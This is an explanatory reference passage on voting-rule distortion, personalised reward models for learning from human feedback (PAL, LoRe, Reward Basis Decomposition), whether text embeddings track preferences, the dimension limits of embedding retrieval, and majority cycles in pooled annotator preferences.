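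Choosing a random voter's favourite guarantees just under 3. The first rule to improve on 3 by a fixed amount came in 2024 and guaranteed 2.753. Two independent papers reduced this to 2.5 in 2026, Shah reached 2.1441, and Cai and colleagues then proved 2.1248. The last two results relied heavily on AI systems. Shah obtained his proofs with GPT-5.6 Sol and checked them himself. Cai and colleagues credit the main ideas of their analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, and they verified part of the proof by computer.

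Both rules build on games like those in Nash learning from human feedback. In one version, a defender chooses a lottery over the candidates and draws from it twice. An attacker then names one candidate, and a random voter picks their favourite of the three. The defender's best lottery is called a stable 2-lottery, and the rule elects one candidate drawn from it. The rule guarantees 7/3, about 2.33, and requires only how often each candidate is the favourite within each group of three.

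With less information about the rankings, the best possible guarantee gets worse:

| What the rule knows | Best guarantee without chance | Best guarantee with chance |
|---|---|---|
| Every voter's full ranking | 3 | 2.11 to 2.12 |
| How often each ranking of any three candidates occurs | 3 to 3.93 | 2.33 |
| The share of voters who prefer a to b, for every pair | 3.11 to 3.93 | 3 |
| Only which candidate wins each pairwise vote | 5 | 4 |

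The range 3.11 to 3.93 comes from *Metric Distortion for Tournament Voting and Beyond* (Charikar, Tan and colleagues, 2025). *Improved Metric Distortion Bounds for Deterministic Weighted-Tournament Voting Rules* (2026) has since improved on it. The third row is also the one that applies to pooled preferences, which record only pairwise shares.

Letting voters report more than a ranking can also help. In *Metric Distortion with Preference Intensities*, Abbaszadeh, Ansarifar and colleagues (2026) consider ballots on which voters can mark some preferences as strong. If a preference counts as strong when the preferred candidate is at most half as far away as the other, and voters always mark strong preferences, the lower bound on distortion falls from 3 to 2 for two candidates, but only to 2.88 for ten. If marking is voluntary, the best guarantee remains 3, because voters might not mark any preferences.

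### When costs do not behave like distances

Every set of rankings fits some placement of voters and candidates if there are enough dimensions, so ballots alone can't show whether costs behave like distances. *Metric Distortion of Social Choice Rules* (2016) reduces the assumption to a condition on costs. For any voters v and v′ and candidates c and c′, it requires

$$d(v,c)\le d(v,c')+d(v',c')+d(v',c).$$

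If c′ is ideal for both voters, two of the terms on the right are zero, so neither voter can dislike c more than the other does. Two voters with the same ideal must therefore dislike every other alternative equally.

Carol and Dan, who share an ideal point but weight the issues differently, violate this condition. The alternative (0, 1) is at a weighted distance of 1 for Carol and 3 for Dan.

Voters may also differ in how much they care about the whole decision. Suppose each voter's loss is their distance from the winner multiplied by a personal number between 1 and K, which isn't an input to the rule. The matching rule then guarantees 3K, and no rule that avoids chance can guarantee less than 2K + 1. The lower bound comes from a case where the losing candidate's supporters are all at that candidate's position and care K times as much as everyone else. If some voters care ten times as much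 as others, the best guarantee is between 21 and 30. These bounds are this reference's own calculations.

The distortion is unlimited if K is unlimited. Kizilkaya, Aggarwal and Micha (2026), in *Metric Distortion of Social Welfare Functions*, find the same problem when a rule has to rank all the candidates and each voter puts their own weight on each place in the ranking. A distortion of 3 is still achievable if these weights are known, but the distortion is unlimited if they aren't. Requiring each voter's weights to add up to one lowers the best guarantee to a multiple of m.

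Using squared distance instead of distance changes the guarantee, even though it can't change any ranking. Put A at 0 and B at 2 on a line. Half the voters are at 1 and barely prefer B, and half are at −0.414. The average squared distance is 0.586 to A and 3.414 to B, a ratio of about 5.83. Anagnostides and colleagues show that the matching rule's distortion is at most 10 for squared distances. By this reference's own calculation, applying the proof above to root-mean-square distances lowers this limit to 9.

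Without any metric, the guarantees are much weaker. Researchers then usually give each voter a utility for every candidate and compare the totals. As Shah explains, these utilities need a common scale, because multiplying one voter's utilities by a million leaves that voter's ranking unchanged. If there are n voters and m candidates, and each voter's utilities add up to one, the best guarantee without chance is of order m². Plurality achieves this because its winner is the first choice of at least n/m voters, and a first choice is worth at least 1/m to each of them. The winner's total utility is therefore at least n/m², while no candidate's total can exceed n. With ten candidates, the best one could have up to 100 times the winner's total utility. The best lottery improves the guarantee to order √m.

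A voting rule can work well when group members' costs behave like distances and poorly when they don't, while the reverse is true of plurality. In 2023, Gkatzelis, Mohamad Latifian and Shah designed rules that come close to the best guarantee in both cases, so a group can limit its losses without knowing which case applies.

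## How do ideal points enter learning from human feedback?

A voting rule chooses from a short list of candidates that voters have ranked, but a chatbot has to answer prompts that nobody has written before. Its developers therefore need a model that predicts which responses people would prefer. They usually build one through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which has three steps.

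First, annotators compare pairs of responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. Second, developers fit a reward model to these choices. Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRe*, describe the standard method, in which each comparison adds a loss of

$$\log\left(1+e^{-(r_{\text{chosen}}-r_{\text{rejected}})}\right).$$

This loss is minus the logarithm of the Bradley–Terry probability of the annotator's choice. It is 0.31 if the chosen response's reward is 1 higher than the other response's, and 1.31 if it is 1 lower. Third, developers train the chatbot to write responses with high reward.

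Geometry enters at the second step, where a large pretrained network turns the prompt and response into an embedding and a final layer turns the embedding into a score. The model therefore assigns positions to responses but not to people. The score can be a very complicated function of the text, but it is the same for everyone, so a standard reward model is not a Euclidean model of people.

Chen and colleagues suggest viewing a reward model as an ideal-point model in which differences in reward represent differences in distance from an ideal point. With only one ideal point, though, this view is compatible with any ranking, because a single ranking can always be represented on a line.

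### How PAL places people

PAL, a framework that Chen and colleagues proposed in 2024 and published in revised form in 2025, gives each user their own ideal point. Fitting each point separately would require many answers from each person, so PAL builds them all from a small number K of prototypes.

In the version called PAL-A, user i has K weights, which can't be negative and add up to one. The user's ideal point is the weighted average of the prototypes $p_1, \dots, p_K$:

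$$a_i = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_{ik}\,p_k.$$

A small neural network f then maps both the response and the ideal point into a new space, and the model ranks responses by

$$\|f(x)-f(a_i)\|^2,$$

where x is the embedding of the prompt and response together. The smaller this number, the more the user likes the response. The map is necessary because distances in the original embedding may not match people's sense of which responses are alike.

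Training begins with random prototypes, weights and map. The algorithm takes a batch of comparisons and, for each one, computes the distances from the user's ideal point to the two options. It then adjusts the prototypes, weights and map to make the users' actual choices more likely. All users' answers shape the map and the prototypes, but only a user's own answers determine that user's weights.

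To place a new user, PAL keeps the map and the prototypes fixed and fits only the weights. Suppose the map changes nothing, the prototypes are at 1 and 9 on a line, and three responses are at 0, 4 and 10. A user with weight w on the second prototype is at 1 + 8w. If they prefer the response at 4 to the one at 0, they are above 2, so w is more than 0.125. If they also prefer it to the one at 10, they are below 7, so w is less than 0.75. Before a new user has answered anything, PAL can use the average of the existing users' weights.

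PAL-B replaces distance with an inner product and lets the ideal point depend on the prompt. Each prototype is a function $g_k$ that turns a prompt into a direction, and the score is

$$f(x)\cdot\sum_{k=1}^{K} w_{ik}\,g_k(\text{prompt}),$$

where x is now the response alone and f(x) always has length 1. If two prototypes point in opposite directions for some prompt, a user with half the weight on each has a vector of zero, and the model predicts that they will choose by tossing a coin. PAL-B then can't distinguish a person who wants a compromise from one who doesn't care, whereas a distance model can.

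### Accuracy for familiar and new users

PAL predicts choices well when researchers build clear differences between users into the data. In one of Chen and colleagues' tests, each simulated user had a single interest, such as art or mathematics, and agreed with statements that expressed it. Accuracy approached 100% once PAL had as many prototypes as there were interests and each user had answered enough questions. In another test, they added colour filters to pairs of images and gave two groups of users different favourite colours. At one strength of this effect, PAL predicted 95.2% of choices correctly, compared with 75.4% for a model with one score for everyone.

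The 2025 version also reports results on summaries of Reddit posts. Its baselines use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. Chen and colleagues measured accuracy on new pairs, both for users from the training data ("seen") and for users who were not in it ("unseen"):

| Method | Seen users | Unseen users |
|---|---|---|
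| Ordinary DPO | 58.9% | 55.4% |
| Personalised DPO, with a separate adjustment for each user | 91.0% | 55.3% |
| PAL-B, small version, two prototypes | 79.5% | 74.7% |
| PAL-B, large version, two prototypes | 92.8% | 91.6% |

PAL used ten comparisons from each unseen user, and with 20 it was as accurate for them as for seen users. According to Chen and colleagues, personalised DPO can only treat a new user as an average one, so the 36-point gap between the two methods mostly reflects the value of asking new users a few questions.

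The task was also easy to personalise, because most users in this dataset always prefer the longer summary and the rest always prefer the shorter one. A single answer would reveal which group a user belongs to.

Extra prototypes made almost no difference when PAL-A predicted annotators' real choices between summaries, which Chen and colleagues had used in 2024. Its accuracy for users seen in training was 59.3% with one prototype, 59.7% with five and 59.5% with ten. A personalised model based on a much larger network reached 61.7%. On Pick-a-Pic, a collection of people's choices between AI-generated images, PAL-B scored 70.0% and PickScore, an established reward model, scored 68.0%. But PAL could beat PickScore even with one prototype, so the higher score isn't evidence that modelling different users helped.

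### When annotators follow a rubric

Chen and colleagues blame the data. Organisers often give annotators a rubric for deciding which response is better and check whether they follow it. The project that collected the Reddit comparisons kept only annotators who agreed well enough with the researchers' own choices. The creators of another image dataset, ImageReward, used agreement with researchers as a criterion for hiring annotators. The resulting choices show how annotators apply the rubric but reveal little about what each of them prefers.

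In the Pick-a-Pic training data, more than one user judged each of 12,487 image pairs, and users disagreed about 701 of them, or 5.6%. There were no disagreements among 2,714 such pairs in the validation and test data. If two people judged each of the 12,487 pairs, a single shared answer per pair could match 97.2% of their judgements. Personalisation could then improve accuracy on these pairs by at most 2.8 percentage points.

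High agreement doesn't prove that the rubric caused it, since one of the two generated images may be much better. To find out, researchers could show the same pairs to one group with a rubric and to another group told only to pick their favourite.

### Mixing rewards instead of averaging points

Bose and colleagues' method, LoRe (short for low-rank reward modelling), drops ideal points altogether. It learns K basis rewards $R_1, \dots, R_K$, each of which scores every response, and mixes them differently for each user:

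$$r_i(x) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_{ik}\,R_k(x).$$

Here x is again a prompt with a response. As in PAL, each user's weights are nonnegative and add up to one, and a new user needs only new weights. Developers could also train one language model per basis reward and combine these models to suit any user, instead of training a separate model for each user.

As Bose and colleagues point out, PAL-B is a special case of LoRe, because we can take $g_k(\text{prompt})\cdot f(\text{response})$ as the k-th basis reward. Even results reported under PAL's name may not test a distance model. For example, *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (2025) computes PAL's reward as the inner product of a response's vector and the user's "ideal point".

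LoRe's published accuracy figures are unreliable. Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, found that the released code formatted rejected responses as Python lists, with brackets and quotation marks, but left chosen responses as plain text, so a model could identify the chosen response from the punctuation. When they fixed this, accuracy on held-out comparisons fell from about 98% to about 59%. They write that correspondence with LoRe's authors confirmed the cause.

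Eldagla and colleagues' own method, Reward Basis Decomposition, splits each user's weights into a part that everyone shares and a personal deviation:

$$w_i = \bar w + \delta_i.$$

If we set every $\delta_i$ to zero after fitting, any loss of accuracy shows how much the personal part contributes. The weights can also be negative, so one user can dislike what another likes, which makes a large difference when K is small. In a test with simulated users who often had opposite preferences, with one basis reward each, LoRe reached 51% accuracy and Reward Basis Decomposition reached 89%. LoRe caught up with two basis rewards, since one can be the negative of the other.

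The next experiments used two datasets that record who made each choice. PRISM contains feedback from 1,500 people in 75 countries, much of it on value-laden prompts, and Community Alignment has about 15,000 participants in five countries. The Community Alignment sample was 200 users with a median of 225 comparisons. An off-the-shelf reward model predicted 64% of held-out choices correctly, LoRe about 61% and Reward Basis Decomposition about 67%. LoRe had fitted 99.5% of its training comparisons, so most of its error was estimation error.

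The whole improvement came from the shared weights. Removing the personal deviations changed accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points on average, and the result was similar for users with at least 250 comparisons. For new users, Eldagla and colleagues found that personal weights were less accurate than the shared weights alone, by 1.2 points when fitted to five comparisons and 0.5 points when fitted to 50. In PRISM, too, a user's own fitted weights predicted their choices no better than another user's did.

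The method can find personal preferences if they are strong enough. Eldagla and colleagues altered PRISM's embeddings so that half the users preferred more of some quality and the other half preferred less. Accuracy rose from 54% to 83%, with about 15 comparisons per user. But the real differences between users may be weaker, or the embeddings may not capture them. The null result therefore shows only that this kind of model could not use any differences between PRISM's participants to predict their choices, not that the participants want the same things.

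The preferences that users share may also depend on the dataset. The shared preferences that Eldagla and colleagues fitted to PRISM predicted 60% of choices in Community Alignment, compared with 64% for the off-the-shelf model.

### How different do the users have to be?

If all the existing users are alike, we can't learn from their answers how someone different would choose. Suppose there are two basis rewards and every user weights them equally. Response a scores 3 on the first and 1 on the second, and response b scores 1 and 2. The responses average 2 and 1.5, so users prefer a. They would also prefer a if it scored 1 and 3, and b scored 2 and 1. But a new user with weights of 0.9 and 0.1 would prefer a in the first case (2.8 against 1.1) and b in the second (1.9 against 1.2).

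Kang (2026), in *Personalized Alignment Revisited*, tries to make the requirement precise. In each round, a user chooses among a few responses and the learner refits a LoRe-style model whose weights can be positive or negative. Regret is the reward users lose when the model's top-ranked response isn't their best one. Kang's theorem states that total regret stays bounded if the users' weights together cover every direction in the shared space that could change somebody's best response. Otherwise, total regret grows at least logarithmically with the number of rounds.

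The second half of the theorem appears to be empty. Kang assumes a fixed set of users, a bounded and closed set of candidate models, and a minimum margin by which each user's best response beats the alternatives. Another of Kang's theorems shows that, under these assumptions alone, any model that recommends worse responses must also predict the existing users' choices measurably worse. If such a model has nearly the right weights for everyone, its error must lie in a direction to which some user's weights are sensitive. The diversity condition therefore always holds, even if all the users are identical. This argument is original to this reference.

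Mistakes in directions that no current user cares about do no harm until a new user arrives, and the theorem doesn't cover new users. Kang's online simulation doesn't test the claim about too little diversity either, because its ten users were designed to be diverse. Kang notes that the practical evidence for personalisation is mixed, and cites work by Rezk and co-authors in which models without personalisation often did as well or better.

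All these methods need to know who gave each answer. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that does not. It looks for a small set of weighted reward functions such that, for each pair of responses, the total weight of the functions that prefer one response matches the share of annotators who prefer it. For the three-person majority cycle, three equally weighted reward functions with the rankings abc, bca and cab match the pooled answers exactly. In general, by this report's calculation, the reward functions of 25 randomly chosen annotators would match the shares to within a root-mean-square error of 10 percentage points. But many sets of functions fit the same shares, so the ones an algorithm finds may not correspond to real groups of people.

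### What K prototypes cannot represent

Suppose that a LoRe model has three basis rewards, and users rank ten responses to one prompt. Each user has only two free weights, because the third is whatever remains of one. A user prefers a to b when

$$\sum_{k=1}^{3} w_{ik}\,\bigl(R_k(a)-R_k(b)\bigr) > 0.$$

This condition is linear in the weights, so each pair of responses divides the triangle of possible users along a straight line. The earlier count of rankings then applies with d = K − 1 = 2, so the model can represent at most 916 of the 3,628,800 rankings. Some of those 916 may require negative weights, which LoRe doesn't allow. With three basis rewards and weights of either sign, as in Reward Basis Decomposition, the maximum is 1,742. If a user's ranking is random, LoRe gets at least 12% of pairs wrong on average, by the same counting argument as for a plane.

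Feedback data usually contain many prompts with two responses each, and one set of weights has to represent a user's choices on all of them. A hundred such comparisons divide the triangle of possible weights into at most 5,051 regions, and all the weights in a region give the same answers. The weights can therefore reproduce at most 5,051 of the roughly 10³⁰ ways to answer 100 questions. Someone who answered at random would disagree with the best available weights on at least 29 of the 100 questions on average. Real people's answers are much less varied, so the error should be smaller. The bounds of 5,051 and 29 were calculated for this reference.

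PAL-B has the same limit, because its scores are also linear in the weights. PAL-A avoids it by averaging the prototypes before applying the nonlinear map. With two prototypes, the possible users form a straight segment, but the map can bend that segment into a curve. For three responses in a plane, an arc around the point equally far from all three can pass through the regions of all six rankings. Two basis rewards allow at most four rankings. PAL-A's limits then depend on the number of dimensions of the new space and how sharply the map can bend. If the map is linear, PAL-A is again limited to K − 1 dimensions.

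This flexibility makes the weights harder to interpret. In LoRe, if every basis reward is higher for a than for b, then every user prefers a to b. But in PAL-A, a user halfway between two prototypes may have preferences that neither prototype has.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that PAL will not generalise to users whose ideal points lie outside the region that the prototypes enclose. We can see who these users are likely to be by asking two questions about a chatbot's responses, one about length and one about tone. Suppose that the users fall into four groups:

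| Share of users | Preferred length | Preferred tone | Correct with K = 1 | Correct with K = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Long | Warm | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| 25% | Short | Warm | 1 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| 20% | Long | Formal | 1 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| 5% | Short | Formal | 0 of 2 | 1 of 2 |

With one basis reward, LoRe predicts the majority's answers for every user and is right 72.5% of the time. With two, each user is a point on a line segment. Each of the two questions divides the segment at one point, so there are only three parts for four groups of users. The most accurate two-reward model leaves out the smallest group. It is right 97.5% of the time overall, but only half the time for that group.

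How a fitted model weights the answers also affects which group it leaves out. LoRe averages the loss within each user, so everyone has equal influence on the basis rewards. Reward Basis Decomposition adds up the loss over all comparisons, so people who answer more questions have more influence. In this example, the group that wants short, formal responses would have to answer many more questions per person than the others to be sure of a place on the segment, and another group would then lose its place. A model with a third basis reward can represent all four groups, but Chen and colleagues found that with more prototypes, each new user has to answer more questions before the model can place them.

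## Do distances between text embeddings track what people prefer?

PAL and LoRe adjust their geometry to fit people's choices. Other systems start from free text and have few or no choices to learn from. In a public consultation, for example, a program can turn each participant's written opinion into an embedding, group people whose embeddings are close together, and assume that people agree with statements close to their own. Polis avoids this assumption because it builds its map from votes.

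The assumption is risky because developers usually train text embeddings on similarity of meaning, which places texts about the same topic close together. But people on opposite sides of a debate write about the same topic, often in the same words. *Embeddings for Preferences, Not Semantics* (Blair, Procaccia and Tambe, 2026) gives the example of a participant who writes that something should be legal because religion has no place in the politics of a free country. One rewrite keeps nearly every word but reverses the opinion, saying that it should be illegal and that religion does have a place. Another expresses the original opinion in new words, saying that laws must stay secular if people are to be free.

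The participant would presumably reject the reversed statement and agree with the reworded one. But sentence-T5-XL, a standard embedding model, places the reversed statement closer to the original (cosine similarity 0.87) than the reworded one (0.82).

### What cosine similarity adds and leaves out

Blair and colleagues assume that, for any one topic, a few directions in the embedding space represent stance, and that preferences depend only on distance in those directions. Split the embedding of a participant's text into a stance part $a_S$ and a remainder $a_T$, which includes wording and style. Let x be a statement the participant prefers to another statement, y. If all embeddings have length 1, x's lead over y in cosine similarity is

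$$a_S\cdot(x_S-y_S)+a_T\cdot(x_T-y_T).$$

In the ideal-point model, x's lead in utility is

$$\|a_S-y_S\|^2-\|a_S-x_S\|^2 = 2\,a_S\cdot(x_S-y_S)+\|y_S\|^2-\|x_S\|^2.$$

Cosine similarity therefore adds a wording term unrelated to preference and leaves out the lengths of the two statements' stance parts.

Suppose the embedding has one coordinate for stance and one for wording, and the participant's text is at (0.6, 0.8). The reversed statement is at (−0.6, 0.8) and the reworded one is at (0.6, −0.8). The stance term is 0.72 higher for the reworded statement, but the wording term is 1.28 higher for the reversed one, so cosine similarity wrongly ranks the reversed statement first.

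The lengths matter when statements differ in how extreme they are. A statement at (1, 0) takes a stronger stance than the participant does. If we ignore wording, its inner product with the participant's text is 0.6, while a statement with the same stance as the participant gets 0.36. As the first section showed, cosine and distance give the same ranking when all items have the same length. Here the stance parts differ in length, even though the complete embeddings don't.

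### Testing embeddings on rewritten opinions

Blair and colleagues tested embedding models on 11 datasets from Polis, from a similar platform called Remesh, and from surveys. In total, 1,462 participants wrote their own opinions and judged some of 3,958 statements. Each test question is a triplet of a participant's text and two statements that the participant judged differently. The model is right if it places the text closer to the preferred statement, so random guessing would be right half the time.

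They also had GPT-4o rewrite real participants' opinions to make 875 hard triplets like the one about religion, each with a reversed and a reworded statement.

| Embedding model | Correct on real statements | Correct on hard triplets |
|---|---|---|
| sentence-T5-XL | 65.2% | 48.3% |
| e5-large-v2 | 60.4% | 26.7% |
| BGE-large | 59.2% | 6.3% |
| all-mpnet-base-v2 | 57.8% | 8.2% |

On the real statements, closeness does help predict preference somewhat. Participants approved of the closest fifth of statements 15 to 20 percentage points more often than the farthest fifth. Blair and colleagues conclude that nearly all of this predictive power comes from wording that happens to correlate with opinion.

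The hard triplets don't establish that much, because their wording differs so sharply. In a sample made in the same way, word overlap with the original text averaged 0.70 for reversed statements and 0.12 for reworded ones, on a scale from 0 to 1. An embedding could fail this test even if it correctly orders two statements by stance whenever their wording is about equally close to the participant's. Participants also didn't vote on the rewritten statements, so the "correct" answers assume that GPT-4o preserved or reversed each opinion as instructed.

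### Retraining on hard triplets

One remedy is to train the embedding model on such triplets. Blair and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4 write opinions on 2,000 political and social issues, and GPT-4o turn them into hard triplets. They then used the Bradley–Terry loss to adjust the model so that cosine similarity was higher for the reworded statements. For sentence-T5-XL, they used only 750 triplets.

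To see why this should help, suppose a model's score is the stance term plus λ times the wording term. Ordinary cosine similarity has λ = 1. Blair and colleagues prove that if the wording term favours the wrong statement on average, whatever the stance parts are, then any λ from 0 up to but not including 1 gives a lower average loss than λ = 1. This is because the loss is convex in λ and already rising at λ = 0, so it keeps rising from there to 1. The loss is therefore lowest at a negative λ. A fully trained model would penalise similar wording instead of ignoring it, so they stop training early.

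Retraining raised sentence-T5-XL's accuracy on hard triplets from 48.3% to 80.0%, and e5-large-v2's from 26.7% to 78.7%. BGE-large reached only 32.8%. On real statements, the gains were only 0.8 to 3.4 percentage points. Sentence-T5-XL improved the most, reaching 68.6%, the highest average among the 26 models that Blair and colleagues compared.

That average gives every dataset the same weight, although four of the 11 have only 58 participants in total. When Blair and colleagues weighted all 442 participants in the test data equally, the gain was 2.0 points. Accuracy rose for 52% of participants and fell for 31%. They also trained on triplets in which wording and stance agreed, which raised average accuracy on real statements to 67.0%. About half of the 3.4-point gain therefore doesn't depend on training with triplets in which wording and stance conflict.

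GPT-4o classified 913 of the retrained model's remaining errors. It attributed 61% to similar wording and 20.5% to participants' texts that revealed too little about their opinions. In the Polis consultation in Bowling Green, where comments are short, errors of the second kind made up 73% of the total. A better embedding can't correct these errors, but asking participants to write more might.

### Fitting a projection to votes

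The other remedy leaves the embedding model unchanged and uses votes to find the directions that matter for one topic. Blair and colleagues learn a matrix L that turns each embedding into 20 coordinates, and predict that a participant with text a values statement x at

$$-\|L^\top a-L^\top x\|^2.$$

This is an ideal-point model in which the ideal point comes from what the participant wrote. PAL needs a new user to compare some responses, but here a new participant only has to write an opinion.

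The projection was right for 77.6% of triplets of real statements and 81.1% of hard triplets, although its training data contained no hard triplets. In the example about religion, it gave the reversed statement a similarity of −0.74 and the reworded one 0.99. With about 50 comparisons per topic, it beat the retrained embedding on real statements. Its accuracy levelled off at about 1,000 comparisons per topic and at about 20 dimensions. Applying a projection to the retrained embedding made little difference on real statements (78.0%) but raised accuracy on hard triplets to 87.4%.

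To test the ideal-point model, Blair and colleagues changed one of its assumptions at a time:

| Model | Correct on real statements | Correct on hard triplets |
|---|---|---|
| Distance after a linear projection | 77.6% | 81.1% |
| Distance after a nonlinear map | 73.5% | 66.5% |
| Distance, with separate projections for participants and statements | 77.0% | 73.7% |
| Inner product after a linear projection | 77.9% | 73.3% |

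They interpret the results as evidence for the ideal-point model. However, distance did better than the inner product only on the rewritten statements. On real statements it did no better, so those judgements can't show whether people want the closest statement or simply more of some quality.

Blair and colleagues suggest that the length term, which the inner product omits, may represent a statement's quality. But in their breakdown of the hard triplets, this term counted against the reworded statement on average in nine of the 11 datasets. Distance may have done better for another reason, such as a different projection found in training.

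The projection may also have learned which statements are popular. The test participants were new, but the projection had learned from other participants' votes on the same pool of statements. Its accuracy was highest, at 88.3% and 85.5%, in two surveys about abortion that had only five and ten statements. On the three Remesh topics, which had 764 to 1,274 statements each, its accuracy was 67.0% to 76.9%. All four models in the table use the participant's text, so comparing them doesn't show how much of the 77.6% accuracy could come from a single ranking shared by all participants.

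There is some evidence that the distances measure strength of preference as well as order. In three surveys, participants rated statements from 0 to 6. The rank correlation between similarity and rating ranged from 0.25 to 0.44 for the original embedding and from 0.33 to 0.72 for the projection. Blair and colleagues pooled the ratings of all participants in a survey, so the correlation can be high only if similarity means roughly the same thing for different people. They still warn against basing binding decisions on such embeddings.

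### Which results can come first?

An embedding can also have too few dimensions for its task. A search engine that uses embeddings returns the k documents whose vectors have the largest inner products with the query's vector. Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, study which sets of k documents some query can retrieve.

Their original argument uses a table with a row for each query and a column for each document. An entry is +1 if the document is relevant to the query and −1 if it isn't. The table's sign rank is the smallest rank (number of independent rows) of any matrix whose entries have these signs. Embeddings with d dimensions produce a matrix of scores with rank at most d. If relevant documents always score higher than irrelevant ones, we can subtract a cutoff from each row to make the relevant documents' scores positive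 and the others negative. This raises the rank by at most one, so d must be at least the sign rank minus one.

Sign ranks can be arbitrarily high, so no fixed number of dimensions can handle every table. But if each query has at most k relevant documents, the sign rank is at most 2k + 1, however many documents there are. Noga Alon, Peter Frankl and Vojtěch Rödl proved this type of bound in 1985, and Weller and colleagues acknowledge in the revised version of their paper that it limits what their original argument shows. *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-based Link Prediction* (2025) uses the same bound for databases of facts because computing the exact sign rank is NP-hard.

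For k = 2, we can number the documents t = 1, 2, 3 and so on, and put document t at (t, t², t³, t⁴). The query vector (420, −142, 20, −1) then gives it a score of

$$441-(t-3)^2(t-7)^2.$$

Documents 3 and 7 score 441, and all the others score less. Replacing 3 and 7 in the formula with any other two document numbers gives a query that puts that pair first. Four dimensions are therefore enough for every pair to come first for some query, even with a million documents.

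Allowing every full ranking takes more dimensions than allowing every set of top results. With ten documents, four dimensions are enough for any of the 45 pairs to come first, but by the earlier count, they allow at most 18,990 of the 3,628,800 full rankings. Allowing all the rankings takes nine dimensions. The number of dimensions needed for sets of k top results depends on k, while the number needed for full rankings grows with the number of documents.

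The four-dimensional placement requires extreme precision. With 1,000 documents, the largest coordinate is 10¹², but document 4 scores only 9 less than documents 3 and 7. Weller and colleagues' revised theorem therefore adds a margin γ. All vectors have length 1, relevant documents must score at least γ above a cutoff, and the others must score at least γ below it. For every set of k out of m documents to be a possible result, the number of dimensions must satisfy

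$$d \ge \frac{\ln\binom{m}{k}}{\ln(1+1/\gamma)}.$$

Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues (2026) show in *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?* that the largest possible margin is about 1/(2√k), and that a number of dimensions proportional to k log(m/k) is necessary and sufficient for a margin of that order. This number grows very slowly with m. For all pairs of 50,000 documents and a margin of 0.35, close to the maximum, Weller and colleagues' formula requires only 16 dimensions, by this reference's calculation.

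Queries with very many relevant documents can be much harder to represent. *Retrieval Needs Multivectors* (2026) constructs patterns of relevance that embeddings with one vector per text can represent only if the number of dimensions grows exponentially with the size of the problem.

### A simple test that embedding models fail

Weller and colleagues also built a test called LIMIT. Each of its 50,000 documents lists things a fictional person likes, and each of its 1,000 queries asks who likes a particular thing. Each query has two correct answers, always drawn from the same 46 people, and the queries cover nearly all of the 1,035 possible pairs. A small version of the test contains only those 46 people's documents.

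| System | Correct documents found in the top 100 of 50,000 | Correct documents found in the top 2 of 46 |
|---|---|---|
| Promptriever, 4,096 dimensions | 18.9% | 54.3% |
| Gemini Embeddings, 3,072 dimensions | 10.0% | 33.7% |
| Qwen3 Embedding, 4,096 dimensions | 4.8% | 19.0% |
| GTE-ModernColBERT, several vectors per text | 54.8% | 83.5% |
| BM25, keyword matching | 93.6% | 97.8% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro, a language model, read all 46 documents together with the 1,000 queries and answered every query correctly. BM25 did well because the queries repeat words from the documents. When Weller and colleagues replaced those words in the documents with synonyms, BM25's score on the small version fell by more than 89%, and most of the embedding models did better.

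Too few dimensions can't be the main reason the embedding models failed on the small version. When Weller and colleagues adjusted the vectors directly to fit the correct answers, without using any text, 12 dimensions were enough for the 46 documents. An embedding model they trained on similar questions about other things people like still found at most 2.8% of the correct documents in its top ten. Training on the test questions themselves raised this to 98.4%, even with only 32 dimensions. So the models had not learned a general way to compute suitable vectors from text.

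## What is lost when many people's feedback is fitted with one reward?

A standard reward model gives each response one score for everybody, however good its embedding is. This works if people broadly agree. If they don't, their pooled preferences can form a cycle that no set of scores can fit, even though each person's own preferences are consistent.

Suppose three equally large groups of annotators compare three answers to a medical question. One group cares most about brevity, one about warmth and one about detail, and they rank the answers abc, bca and cab respectively. As with the three people in the first section, the majorities form a cycle, since two-thirds of the annotators prefer a to b, another two-thirds prefer b to c, and another two-thirds prefer c to a. The best Bradley–Terry fit gives all three answers the same score, so training a chatbot on this reward doesn't teach it to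 favour any of them, although every annotator has a favourite.

### When one reward can agree with every majority

In *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) require only that whenever a majority prefers one response to another, the preferred response has the higher reward. This is a weaker condition than a Bradley–Terry fit. They prove that if no pair is tied, such a reward exists exactly when the majority preferences contain no cycle.

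If the preferences form a cycle, no reward can match them, because it would have to fall at every step and still return to its starting value. If there is no cycle, some response must beat all the others. If every response lost to another, we could keep moving to one that beats the current one until we returned to a response we had already visited, which would be a cycle. We give the unbeaten response the highest reward and repeat with the rest. We only need to check groups of three, because any longer cycle includes three responses that form a cycle themselves.

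A Bradley–Terry reward can fail even when this condition holds. Suppose a beats b, b beats c, and a beats c, each 60% of the time. Rewards of 3 for a, 2 for b and 1 for c rank every pair as the majority does. But a Bradley–Terry model that matches the first two percentages predicts 69% for the third, so it can't match all three.

### How likely is a cycle?

Liu and colleagues also prove that with three or more annotators and n responses, the probability of at least one cycle is at least

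$$1 - c_1 e^{-c_2 n}$$

for some positive constants c₁ and c₂. It therefore approaches one very quickly as the number of responses grows. They prove this first for the random rankings of an impartial culture.

Three annotators' rankings of any three responses form a cycle with probability 1/18. We can divide 100 responses into 33 non-overlapping groups of three, with one left over. Cycles occur independently in these groups, so the chance of at least one cycle is at least 1 − (17/18)³³, or about 85%. With 300 responses, it is at least 99.7%.

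The second version of the theorem allows some responses to be more popular than others. In the Luce model, each response has a positive weight. An annotator builds a ranking by drawing responses one at a time, with probabilities proportional to the weights of those that remain. If three responses have weights of 4, 2 and 1, the chance that three annotators produce a cycle falls from 5.6% to 2.5%, by this reference's calculation. But as long as all the weights stay within fixed limits, a cycle is still almost certain when there are enough groups of three responses.

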